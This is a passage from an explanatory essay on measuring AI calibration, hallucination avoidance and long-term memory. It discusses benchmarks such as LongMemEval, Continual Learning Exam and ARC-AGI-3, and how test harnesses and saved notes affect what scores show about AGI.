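Some of the official answers were also wrong, so a model could be penalised for justified confidence. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected many of the questions and answers. With these corrections, the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from 40% to 48%, and its calibration error fell from 56% to 49%. On the revised questions alone, the error fell from 74% to 45%.

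Even the corrected figures suggest that Gemini 3 Pro was extremely overconfident. A model with 48% accuracy would have a calibration error of 49% if it claimed 97% confidence every time. The same rough calculation on the original exam gives a confidence of 96% for Gemini 3 Pro and 93% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model with 4.6% accuracy and a calibration error of 88%. The newer model's error was much smaller, but apparently only because it got more answers right, since its confidence seems to have been just as high.

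### Routine reports and open conjectures

Later in 2026, calibration ranged from almost perfect to very poor, depending on the task. In *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026), two leading models read police reports of road crashes and estimated the probabilities of facts about each crash. Across 2,465 judgements, one model's calibration error was 0.0027, about a quarter of a percentage point, while the other's was more than 0.02.

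In mathematical research, by contrast, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra greatly overestimated what it could solve. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked the model to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis that, by its own estimate, it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave a probability for each and then worked on them for about three weeks. The researchers excluded 13 that had already been solved or were faultily worded. According to its estimates, the model should have solved about 54 of the remaining 87, but it solved nine.

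Most mathematicians would be pleased with the model's nine new results, and a computer has checked the proofs, though a few rely on assumptions it couldn't check. The model's confidence was slightly informative. It solved 24% of the problems it had given itself at least a 75% chance of solving, and 7% of the others. But its Brier score was 0.351, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have got by saying 50% every time.

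Grouping the forecasts into the bands that Khaitan and colleagues report splits the Brier score into a reliability of about 0.267, a resolution of 0.010 and an uncertainty of 0.093. Most of the poor score therefore came from inflated percentages. Replacing each band's forecasts with the share of problems solved would have reduced the score to about 0.083. Forecasting 10% for every problem would have scored 0.093, so the model's ability to pick out the easier problems lowers the score by only about 0.01. This figure is uncertain because it is based on only nine successes.

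The way the model chose the problems probably exaggerated its overconfidence. If someone makes rough estimates for many problems and keeps only the most promising, many of the estimates kept will be too high by chance. Problems chosen by somebody else would have been a fairer test. OpenAI has also released stronger models since.

Direct comparisons with people are rare. Two models had better Brier scores than the only human tester on *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a small private set of multiple-choice questions. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.103 and was consistently underconfident, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Larger models and those that reasoned for longer generally did better, but newer models weren't always better than older ones. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a more consistent trend on a different measure. When models judge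 whether one text is faithful to another, the newer ones give verdicts that better fit their own stated confidence, though they can still be confidently wrong.

### How Hendrycks and colleagues test for hallucinations

Hendrycks and colleagues award a system 4 points for avoiding hallucinations. Examiners switch off internet search and other tools for this test, because the researchers regard looking facts up as a workaround that hides a weakness in memory. Some sample questions have false premises, such as one about the strategy that won Napoleon his South African campaign. Others ask for facts the system may not know, including Hendrycks's birthday. The system must also have a hallucination rate below 5% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

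Hendrycks and colleagues describe no partial credit, so a model that reduced its hallucination rate from 50% to 6% would still score zero. The zeros for GPT-4 and GPT-5 therefore don't mean that these models always hallucinated.

The 5% limit is also ambiguous, because the researchers don't specify whether it applies to all questions or only to those the system attempts. Suppose a system attempts ten questions out of 100, gets four wrong and declines the other 90. Its hallucination rate is 4% of all questions but 40% of its attempts. If the limit applies to all questions, a system could meet it by declining every one, without showing that it can tell when it is wrong. It would still lose points for general knowledge elsewhere in the framework.

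The questions with false premises need a human comparison, as the one about Moses and the ark does, because some educated adults would probably accept the premise and start describing Napoleon's strategy.

### Whether to include calibration in a definition of AGI

The best argument for including calibration is that people can't safely delegate work without knowing roughly how often, and where, mistakes will occur. Suppose a company gives a system 1,000 invoices and it processes 95% of them correctly. If it marks 100 as doubtful, including 45 of the 50 with mistakes, a clerk who checks those 100 can fix all but five of the mistakes. If it instead gives every invoice a 95% chance of being correct, it is perfectly calibrated, but the clerk has to check all 1,000 to find the mistakes.

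One argument against including calibration is that people are bad at it. Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that people who say they are certain are often wrong, and Khaitan and colleagues note that mathematicians can spend years on problems they never solve. A definition based on what educated adults can do shouldn't demand near-perfect calibration.

It is also debatable whether calibration is an ability, since it may be mostly a habit that training creates or removes. GPT-4's calibration got worse when OpenAI trained it to give better answers, though the model had probably not become less intelligent. A developer can also correct a system's percentages from the outside. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra solved about 5% of the conjectures it had given a 50–59% chance, so a simple program could make it seem much better calibrated by replacing those forecasts with "5%", even though the model would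 have learned nothing.

This is a good reason to leave calibration error out of a definition of AGI, but it doesn't apply to resolution. If a system gives its right and wrong answers the same confidence, adjusting the percentages can't separate them. A correction may also fail on new kinds of work. The adjustment that suits unsolved conjectures would make sensible forecasts about crash reports less accurate, so a system that does both has to recognise when it is likely to be wrong.

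The definition should therefore include the ability to tell good answers from bad ones, with adults as the standard. Examiners could set confidence targets of 50%, 75% and 90% and compare the scores of people and AI systems. They shouldn't select questions because machines get them wrong, as Humanity's Last Exam did. They would also have to account for AI systems recalling far more facts than any one person, which would raise the systems' scores even if they couldn't tell which of their answers were wrong. The simplest solution is to give each group questions that it answers correctly about 60% of the time, so that a system can't outscore people just by recalling more facts.

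## Long-term memory: recalling events and learning procedures

An assistant who knows when she is unsure can look things up, but she shouldn't have to look up the same thing every morning. Most of a language model's knowledge comes from training that ended before its release. Tests of long-term memory measure what a system learns after that training, such as what happened in Monday's meeting or how a particular office wants its invoices filed.

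### Events, facts and skills

In 1972 the psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished memory for events from memory for facts. Semantic memory holds general knowledge, such as the fact that birds fly. Episodic memory holds particular events, with their time, place and circumstances. *Episodic Memories Generation and Evaluation Benchmark for Large Language Models* (Huet, Ben Houidi and Rossi, 2025) gives the example that the word "France" might remind someone of their first trip abroad. People can put both kinds of memory into words. Psychologists later separated them from procedural memory, which is knowing how to do something, such as ride a bicycle, and usually comes from practice.

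The best evidence for this separation came from Henry Molaison, whom researchers called H.M. to protect his privacy. In 1953 a surgeon treated his severe epilepsy by removing tissue from both sides of his brain, including much of the hippocampus. Afterwards H.M. could hold a conversation and remember his childhood, but formed almost no new memories of events. The psychologist Brenda Milner once asked him to remember the number 584. He managed it for 15 minutes by continually doing sums with the digits. A minute or so after he stopped, he had forgotten the number and didn't know that anyone had given him one.

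Milner also asked H.M. to trace the outline of a star while watching his hand in a mirror. This is difficult at first because the mirror reverses some of the movements. Over three days he made fewer and fewer mistakes, although each day he had no memory of having tried before. A test of memory for events therefore can't replace a test of learning by practice. His IQ was 112 after the operation, slightly higher than before it. An IQ test takes place in one sitting, so a person can do well on it without forming lasting memories.

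*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) compares language models to people with amnesia because the models start afresh in every session. The comparison with H.M. works for events but not for skills, because H.M.'s drawing improved without any notes. A language model that has a file of notes but never changes internally can read that it practised yesterday, but it will do no better today unless the notes explain what to do differently.

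### Three ways to retain something

An AI system can keep information in its context window, in an outside store or in its weights, the numbers inside the model that determine its output. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which introduces a test for AI agents, describes learning with one formula:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the model's weights, s is what the surrounding software has saved, and e is the latest experience. U is the procedure that updates θ, s or both based on e. If a system only reads something in its context window, neither θ nor s changes, so nothing remains when the window is cleared.

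Suppose a woman tells an AI assistant in March that she is allergic to peanuts. The simplest way to retain this is to leave her message in the context window. The software adds each new message to a record of the conversation and gives the model the whole record each time it answers. The model can use the information about her allergy for as long as the conversation continues and the record fits. However, long records take more computation to process, and the model may miss the sentence about her allergy among thousands of others.

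An outside store can hold far more. A typical system works in four steps:

1. The software divides past conversations into pieces, or the model writes short notes about them, such as "allergic to peanuts".
2. A second model converts each piece into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. When the woman asks a question in June, the software converts the question in the same way and finds the pieces with the most similar numbers.
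4. It copies those pieces into the context window, where the model reads them.

Software that looks up saved notes can't take a user's allergy into account if nobody wrote it down or if the search misses it. A request for a Thai recipe doesn't mention allergies, so the software might find notes about last month's dinners instead. The notes may also contain both an old address and a new one, and the software may return the wrong one.

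The third way is to change the weights. A developer, or the system itself, turns the experience into training examples and adjusts the weights until the model tends to give the right answer. The model can then answer without the original message or a search. Language models acquire their general knowledge this way, but the same weights also support everything else the model can do. *Continual Learning Exam* recounts that researchers showed in 1989 that training a neural network on new material could overwrite what it had already learned, a problem now called catastrophic forgetting. Developers can reduce it by mixing old examples into the new training, or by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of extra ones.

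### Remembering past conversations

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LongMemEval*, tested whether chat assistants could remember what users had told them. They wrote 500 questions and hid the answers in long histories of conversations. The user usually reveals the important fact in passing, for example by asking for help with car insurance instead of announcing the purchase of a new car. The questions cover five abilities:

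- finding a detail in a past conversation;
- combining details from several conversations;
- using the latest information when a fact has changed;
- working out when things happened;
- declining to answer when the user never mentioned the subject.

The shorter version has about 115,000 tokens of history per question, and the longer one about 1.5 million. GPT-4o answered 87% of the questions correctly when it received only the relevant conversations, but 61% with the whole shorter history in its context window. That history still included the relevant conversations, so the additional text must have caused the drop.

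The researchers also tested the memory feature of ChatGPT, which saved facts about the user between conversations. In August 2024, human testers held three to six conversations with it and then asked a question in a new one. Running on GPT-4o, ChatGPT answered 58% of 97 questions correctly, compared with 92% for the same model when it could read the full conversations. ChatGPT tended to overwrite important facts as the conversations went on, while Coze, a rival product that scored 33%, often failed to save facts the user mentioned indirectly. These products have since changed, but the comparison shows how much accuracy a system can lose by saving selected facts instead of the original text.

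### Remembering what happened in a book

Huet and colleagues designed a test for episodic memory. They had a language model write a book of about 100,000 tokens, with each chapter describing one main event at a stated time and place. The tested model is given some details of an event and must supply others. It might have to list every date on which a character visited a certain museum, or name the last place where anyone saw her. For some questions, the correct answer is that no event matches. Because the book was invented for the test, a model can't have learned the answers in training.

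The researchers tested all three ways of retaining the book with the same small model, GPT-4o mini. The table shows the average F1 score, which is 1 for a complete list with nothing extra and falls with each missing or invented item.

| Where the information was | No matching event | One event | Two events | Three to five | Six or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
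| Outside store | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Weights | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.19 |

The outside store did better than the context window, probably because it gave the model less irrelevant text to read. The 0.83 for the weights is less impressive than it looks, because the model had trained on the questions about single events together with their answers and only had to repeat them. It couldn't combine those answers to answer questions about several events, and it invented an answer every time the right one was "none".

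Larger models did better, but they also had trouble with sequences of events. When a question involved at least two events, no system identified the latest one more than 36% of the time, and none gave a complete list more than 18% of the time. All the models date from 2024.

A model with the whole book in its context window doesn't need to remember it, and the same is true of a shopping list. A person who had read the book once and put it away couldn't answer many of the questions, so a perfect score would be far above the human level.

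Questions about order are also weakened as a test of episodic memory because people can answer some of them by inference. Someone can work out that a wedding came before a divorce without remembering either. *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) describes this kind of inference as one possible explanation of how people remember order. Huet and colleagues partly guard against it by generating each chapter independently, so the plot gives few clues. But the chapters contain explicit dates, which a model can sort.

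### Harder memory tests in 2026

Context windows have grown enough that many current models can read the shorter *LongMemEval* histories all at once. *Memanto* (2026), which presents a new memory system, cites recent analyses suggesting that scores on such tests depend increasingly on how well a model reasons about text and less on the design of its memory system. Newer tests therefore use much longer histories or measure something other than recall of facts.

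*LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests memory systems on records of AI agents' attempts to use websites such as an online shop and an office help desk. Each history of such records contains up to 115 million tokens, more than 100 times what fits in a million-token context window. The 451 questions cover what an experienced colleague would know, including where a button is, which steps complete a task and which recurring problems to avoid. A memory system receives the records one by one and then has to supply the relevant extracts to a small language model, which answers the question.

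Without any extracts, the small model got about 1% of the questions right. A simple similarity search raised this to 40%. The best system, a coding agent that used special instructions to search the records as files, reached 72.5% but took about two minutes per question.

Missed retrieval doesn't explain all the remaining errors. In a separate trial, the researchers gave a coding agent only the records that contained the answers. It answered 90% of the questions correctly overall, but only 52% of those about recurring problems. Even with the right records, the agent apparently struggled to work out what had gone wrong. The experiment used small models, so a stronger one might do better.

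Two other tests focus on facts that change. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) simulates weeks or months of use and deducts marks when a system relies on outdated or deleted information. The four language models tested often did so, and six dedicated memory systems offered only limited improvement. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) judges agents by what they do with the latest information. For example, if a customer has moved, such a test would check where the agent sends a parcel, because an agent can state the new address correctly and still use the old one.

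### Ten points for memory

Hendrycks and colleagues divide their 10 points for long-term memory storage among nine tasks:

| Type of memory | Task | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Associative (4 points) | Match names with faces, voices or biographical details | 2 |
| | Follow a user's preferences without a reminder | 1 |
| | Carry out a procedure when given its name | 1 |
| Meaningful (3 points) | Recall a story | 1 |
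| | Recall a film | 1 |
| | Recall past events and their order | 1 |
| Verbatim (3 points) | Repeat a short text exactly | 1 |
| | List the members of a set | 1 |
| | Reproduce a diagram or layout | 1 |

GPT-5 scored zero for all three types. Only one task in the group is explicitly about procedures. The examiner teaches the system a procedure, such as a secret code, and later asks the system to use it, referring to it by name. This tests whether the system remembers the steps, whereas H.M.'s tracing test measured improvement with practice.

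In most of the examples, the examiner asks the question after "48 hours' worth of experiences", and in some after a week's worth. It is unclear what this means for a chatbot, which has no experiences while nobody is using it. If the experiences consisted only of text, the delay might not be very demanding. A person reading for eight hours a day would read about 240,000 words in two days, which would fit in a context window of a million tokens. The researchers require the test to take place in a new session, so a system can't pass by keeping the text in its context window.

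They also require examiners to disable external tools, but their only example is internet search. They don't specify whether saved chat history is an external tool or part of the system. When OpenAI released GPT-5, ChatGPT could already save facts about its users and refer to past conversations, and it had shown some ability to remember as early as the 2024 tests. GPT-5's zero therefore makes most sense as a score for the model without those features, or as the result of very strict marking.

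Other parts of their paper suggest that they wouldn't count saved history as long-term memory. They regard long context windows, database retrieval and internet search as workarounds. Their suggested example of real long-term memory is a component that keeps adjusting the model's weights.

Yet the tasks wouldn't always distinguish a system's own memory from an outside store. One example involves remembering a preference for the Oxford comma, the comma before "and" in a list. A system could pass by saving one sentence and reading it at the start of each session. Six of the ten points are for tasks that an examiner could set entirely in text, and a complete, searchable chat history might earn all six. The other four depend at least partly on images, sound or video. GPT-5's total could therefore rise from 57 to as much as 63, without any change to the model, if an outside store counted as the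 system's own memory.

No published score shows whether the zero still applies to the systems of late 2026. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* claims that GPT-6 Astra can teach itself during a session but that "the learning dies with the run". This opinion is based mainly on Astra's performance in unfamiliar games, and it applies to the model during those games. Agents such as OpenAI's Codex can save notes and instructions for later sessions. A zero is probably still fair for a model without such storage, but it badly underestimates what the complete products can remember. Examiners should test each system with the storage on and with it off, and publish both scores.

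### Measuring improvement with practice

Suppose an AI agent processes 100 insurance claims in a row. It gets 50% of the first 20 right and 70% of the last 20. It may have learned from experience, or the last 20 may have been easier. To find out, an examiner can give the last 20 to a copy of the agent with an empty memory. If the copy gets 65% right, experience raised the agent's score by only five percentage points. The examiner should then give the experienced agent some new claims like the first ones, to check that it can still handle them.

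*ContinualSkillBench* (2026) reports the difference in agents' performance between doing tasks in sequence and doing each one independently. It has five series of 100 tasks, ordered partly so that skills from earlier tasks will be useful later. After each task, the agent receives feedback and can save a new skill or revise an old one.

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) likewise measure gain in a way that separates learning from prior ability in *Continual Learning Bench*. Their tasks include software engineering, database searches and forecasting the spread of disease, according to *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), which applies the same general idea to machine-learning research. Asawa and colleagues found that agents often drew conclusions that fitted only their latest observations, or failed to reuse what they had learned. An agent with the first fault might see one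 fraudulent insurance claim from Ohio and start to suspect every claim from there.

Asawa and colleagues found that keeping past experience in the context window worked better than the dedicated memory systems they tested. A memory system has to select what to save before anyone knows what will be useful, and a short summary may leave out a detail that is needed later. But this advantage lasts only while the experience fits in the window.

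*Continual Learning Exam* is closer to a real job. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 jobs, each with five assignments in the same role. An agent must pass one assignment before it can attempt the next. Later assignments build on earlier ones, for example by using the same files or requiring the agent to remember someone's preferences. The models' weights stay fixed, but the agents can save notes and skills. In one version of the test, an agent that fails an assignment gets feedback and one more try.

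The best agent, Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the 600 assignments and completed 23.3% of the jobs. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, passed 33.2% of the assignments. Across 17 combinations of model and software, feedback and a second attempt raised the median score by 5.3 percentage points. That increase doesn't reliably measure learning, because an agent could correct one report without learning anything that would help with the next.

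The 47.7% also counts every assignment that the agent never reached as a failure. Claude Code passed 286 assignments, 28 of which were the last in their job. The other 258 passes each unlocked another assignment. It must therefore have attempted 378 assignments, these 258 plus the first in each of the 120 jobs, and it passed about 76% of them.

If Claude Code had passed every assignment with that same probability, it would have completed about 25% of the jobs. It completed 23%, so these totals provide no evidence that it improved as each job went on. Later assignments may have been harder, which could hide some learning. Researchers could check this by giving the later assignments to a fresh agent that had the necessary files but no experience of the earlier ones.

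### Patel's argument about learning on the job

In his June 2025 essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argued that the lack of this kind of learning is the main obstacle to AI taking over much of office work. He had spent more than 100 hours trying to get language models to help with his podcast, for example by tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and rated their work about five out of ten.

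Patel accepted that a model's first attempt might be better than a new employee's, but complained that he couldn't teach it to improve. A human editor whose first clips are mediocre gradually learns what the audience likes and which mistakes to avoid, and is much more useful after six months. The model stays about as good as it was on the first day, except for any improvement its user can get by rewriting the instructions.

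Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone in the following way. A student tries to play and makes a mistake. The teacher sends the student away, writes down what went wrong and gives the notes to another student who has never touched a saxophone. He argued that no student is likely to play well at the first attempt, however good the notes become, because much of what people learn from practice is difficult to put into words.

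The usual reply is that long context windows and written notes are enough. Language models can learn a new task from examples in the context window, without changing their weights. Even Patel observed that a model would pick up his preferences during a long session, but lose them when it ended. If sessions can hold weeks of reading, and the model writes good notes before each one closes, it may not need any other way to learn. Khoja and Hiscott quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying in August 2025 that "models learn within the context" and that developers could train them to do it better.

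Notes also have advantages over human experience. A manager can read and correct them, and a company can give the same notes to 1,000 agents in a moment. An experienced employee can't transfer six months of learning to a colleague so easily. A language model also doesn't have to practice physical skills such as typing, so for much office work, a precise written procedure or a small program may be all it needs.

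The test results give each side some support. The success of the context window in *Continual Learning Bench* suggests that models can learn a fair amount without changing their weights. But the same agents often failed to reuse their experience, and Khoja and Hiscott argue that even a very long context window isn't practical for weeks or months of work. On the evidence so far, notes work well for facts and for procedures that someone can spell out, but nobody has shown that they can replace the judgement a good editor develops over six months.

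A direct test of Patel's objection would give an AI agent and a newly hired person the same job, with the same feedback, for six months. Examiners would then compare the agent with a fresh copy of itself and the employee with a new recruit. If the agent's notes gave it as large an advantage as the employee had, the objection would fail, whether or not the agent's weights had changed.

### Teaching a model by changing its weights

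Researchers are also trying to make models learn more directly. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT had a model write its own training material:

1. The model reads a passage and writes several sets of notes, such as lists of facts that follow from it.
2. For each set of notes, the researchers train a separate copy of the model on them.
3. They ask each copy questions about the passage without showing it the text.
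4. They then train the original model to write more notes like those that produced the best results.

The model, with 7 billion weights, originally answered 33% of the questions correctly. Training it on the passage itself made almost no difference. After training on its own notes, it answered 47% correctly, about the same as after training on notes written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. People also often remember a text better after putting it into their own words.

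The method has serious limits. As the model learned more passages, it did worse on questions about earlier ones, a long-known problem called catastrophic forgetting. Testing each set of notes took 30 to 45 seconds, and the researchers needed questions with known answers to decide which notes were good. An agent working in an office would rarely have such questions about what it had learned that day.

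*Nested Learning* (2025), by Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google, addresses forgetting through the model's design. Some parts of the model update often to adapt to the text it has just processed, while others change rarely and so preserve older knowledge. The researchers' model Hope, built on this principle, averaged about 57% on a set of language and common-sense tests, compared with about 52% for a standard model of the same size.

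That is a promising result for the design, but those tests measure what a model learned in its original training. They don't show that Hope could remember a conversation from last week or get better at a job. The largest version tested also had only 1.3 billion weights, probably far fewer than a leading commercial model.

Even a successful method would create practical problems. A company couldn't put every customer's private information into one shared model, so it would need separate weights for each customer, probably as a small addition to the main model. It would also have to check that the model was still safe after each update. Removing one mistaken belief from a model's weights is also much harder than deleting an incorrect note.

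### Forecasting progress from zero

Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to close most of the remaining gaps in the ten-ability framework, but they think memory storage needs a breakthrough about as large as the one that produced the first reasoning models in 2024. Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model with a total score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Memory storage is worth 10 points, so no model could score that high unless someone had largely solved it.

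The essay *Continual Learning* rejects such forecasts. It distinguishes between storing experiences and learning from them, and argues that current systems have made no measurable progress on the second. Forecasters cannot extrapolate a trend from a score that has stayed at zero. The essay concludes that any confident date for AGI is an illusion if AGI requires continual learning (acquiring new knowledge and skills after training without losing the old).

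This is a good reason for wide error bars, but the zero is partly due to the scoring. As with hallucinations, a system that improved from remembering none of a story to remembering half of it might still get no credit. *ContinualSkillBench* and *Continual Learning Bench* measure smaller gains. They are too new to show a trend, but if examiners run the same tests on each new generation of models, forecasters will have one within a few years. Until then, a date like Khoja's depends mostly on a judgement about how soon researchers will make a breakthrough, and on whether the examiners count saved notes.

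## Whether tools, notes and test software count towards a pass

An examiner has to allow or forbid several aids, including saved notes. A language model can also search the web or run code if its harness supports it, so the same model may fail a test in one harness and pass it in another. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 are the best-known example.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 short computer games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys, click on a square or undo a move. There are no instructions, so the player has to experiment to find out what the keys do and how to win, then combine what they have learned in harder levels. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so general knowledge is little help. Anyone can play 25 of the games,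 and the foundation keeps the other 110 private.

The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), sets out a score based on the number of moves. Ten members of the public tried each game. If h is the median number of moves among the people who completed a level, and a is the number an AI system needs, the system's score for that level is

(h/a)²

A system that takes 20 moves where the median person took 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 40 scores about 6%. The software stops a system that reaches five times the human number of moves. Later levels count for more, and a system can't score over 100% on a whole game however few moves it makes. Only moves count, so a model can run for an hour between moves without lowering its score.

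ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, which means that at least two of the ten testers finished each one. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

### What the software threw away

At first ARC Prize gave every model the same short prompt and no tools, and carried each reply over to the model's next turn. It argued that a future AGI wouldn't need special help with a new task. It had also hired researchers to build harnesses for three of the public games, and then tried these harnesses on the rest. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on one game from 0% to 97.1% but left it at 0% on another. *ARC-AGI-3* presents this as evidence that such harnesses work only on games their designers have seen. The example supports that claim less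 clearly than it might, because neither game was among the three, but it does show that a harness's benefit can vary widely between games.

In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%. It found that the test software was making the model forget in two ways:

- After every move, the software discarded the model's private reasoning. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them.
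- Once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, the software deleted the oldest messages, so the model lost its early moves as well.

A person in the same position would have to look through a list of their own moves before every turn and guess what they had been trying to do. OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises old messages instead of deleting them. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

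Chollet largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he would allow general settings that every customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. He still ruled out harnesses that were made for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format.

ARC Prize now reports two kinds of result. Its standard harness is the same for every company and carries forward the notes that a model chooses to write. Its "Provider Adapter" harness uses the company's own features for managing the conversation, which for OpenAI are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores on 55 of the private games, with the cost of each run (rounded here to the nearest $100):

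| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% ($26,100) | 98.6% ($17,300) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,300) | 98.4% ($18,100) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,700) | 99.9% ($18,800) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,100) | 98.4% ($19,300) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,200) | 98.0% ($21,300) |
| None | 35.2% ($49,800) | 96.7% ($23,500) |

Surprisingly, the bottom row shows that Astra did twice as well in the standard harness with reasoning switched off as it did with a little reasoning. This may be because a model that can't reason in private has to think in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even without reasoning. It should have had little private reasoning to retain in that run, so much of the improvement probably came from how the software handled the rest of the conversation. ARC Prize didn't test the two settings separately,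 so this is a guess.

### What each score supports

The Provider Adapter preserves something much like a player's memory of the last few minutes. Someone who clicks on a red square to see whether it opens a door will remember, two moves later, why they clicked on it. ARC Prize's human testers all had this kind of memory, so in this respect testing with the adapter is closer to how they were tested.

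The standard harness makes the model depend on notes, much like the students in Patel's saxophone example, who have only a predecessor's notes to learn from. Writing notes good enough to work from is a useful skill, but none of the human testers had to do it.

The 62.7% is still the right figure for comparing companies, because every model faces the same conditions. It is a very large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Many news reports instead compared that 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the technology news site made this mistake too.

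It is harder to compare this result with a typical person's score. The 62.7% is higher than OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average tester, but that estimate is for the public games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier than the private ones, while the testing policy on ARC Prize's website in November described them as harder than the set used for Astra.

The 99.9% instead supports the claim that Astra can learn small unfamiliar games at least as efficiently as people when it has software available to any OpenAI customer. At maximum effort with the adapter, it needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But people can finish most of the games in a few minutes, so even a perfect score doesn't show whether Astra would remember a game the next day.

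ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but declined to call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Many of the skills people acquire lack the fixed rules and definite goals of the games. When ARC Prize launched the test, it said a near-perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, so it didn't change its standard in response to Astra's success. Chollet said around the time of the launch that rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor. ARC Prize still holds that position.

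### The case against workarounds

Hendrycks and colleagues call it a "capability contortion" when a system uses a strength, such as a long context window, to cover for a weakness. They argue that these workarounds hide missing abilities and so mislead people about how close AGI is. They therefore prefer to test each ability separately instead of setting general tasks that a system might complete by "compensatory strategies".

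H.M. demonstrated the problem when he kept a number in mind by doing sums with its digits. Someone who tested him after ten minutes would have thought his memory was fine.

Astra's retained reasoning doesn't fit this description very well. A person playing a short game also relies on what they currently have in mind, so the adapter mostly restores something that the earlier software removed. The objection is much stronger when a company uses the same method to replace memory over days or weeks.

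### The case for testing the whole system

People use aids all the time. Someone who can divide a 50-digit number on paper but not in their head still knows how to divide. Accountants use spreadsheets and lawyers look up cases, and an employer assessing them wouldn't take these away. An employer buying an AI product would also be buying the whole product, and would have little reason to care which part of it stored a customer's address.

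The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made a stronger version of this argument in 1998. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down everything he needs to remember in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while another visitor recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does the same job for Otto as memory does for the other visitor, so it should count as part of his mind. On this view, a model's notes could count as its memory if they were always available and it used them as readily as Otto uses his notebook.

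But Otto wrote the notebook himself. If a friend had followed him around and whispered directions, we would give the friend some of the credit. ARC Prize built a harness that gives the friend's kind of help, with as much human intelligence in it as possible, and it scored 95.3% on the public games. Another program scores 100% on them by replaying the moves of human players. Memory and code tools help only if the model can use them. OpenClaw, a harness with both that ARC Prize adapted for the games, scored only 5.2%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*.

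In an experiment with a harness called PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run code, and it built its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find a route, then added others to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. The human testers had neither code nor a scratch pad, so ARC Prize rightly treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools. But Astra deserves credit for writing the programs, just as a person would.

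Where an aid comes from therefore matters more than where it is located. A system given a general aid, such as a notebook or a programming language, still has to work out how to use it. A harness that already contains a strategy for the test does part of the system's work. Some cases will be hard to classify. TNW reports that an Nvidia harness took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level, and an examiner would need to see how much information about the games Nvidia's engineers had built into the harness.

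### A job that takes weeks

Imagine a company asks an AI system to move ten years of customer records into new software, a job that would take a person about four weeks. On the third day, the system discovers that one branch used to write dates with the month before the day. In the fourth week, it comes across another box of that branch's records.

A bare model would have forgotten the branch's habit, and probably the whole job, as soon as its context window was cleared. A person without notes would do the job badly, but would at least remember that something was strange about the dates. Hendrycks and colleagues are right that the model lacks an ability people have.

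However, nobody would ask a person to do this job without notes, so it would be strange to ask a machine to. For a job like this, it makes sense to test the whole system. The argument about workarounds then becomes a prediction that notes and summaries will replace memory less well as the weeks go by.

This is plausible because repeated summarising can lose details. If each summary loses 2% of the details that will matter later, and the system summarises its work twice a day for 20 working days, only about 45% of the earliest details will survive. The system could avoid this loss by saving the original records, but it would then have to realise in the fourth week that there was something to look up.

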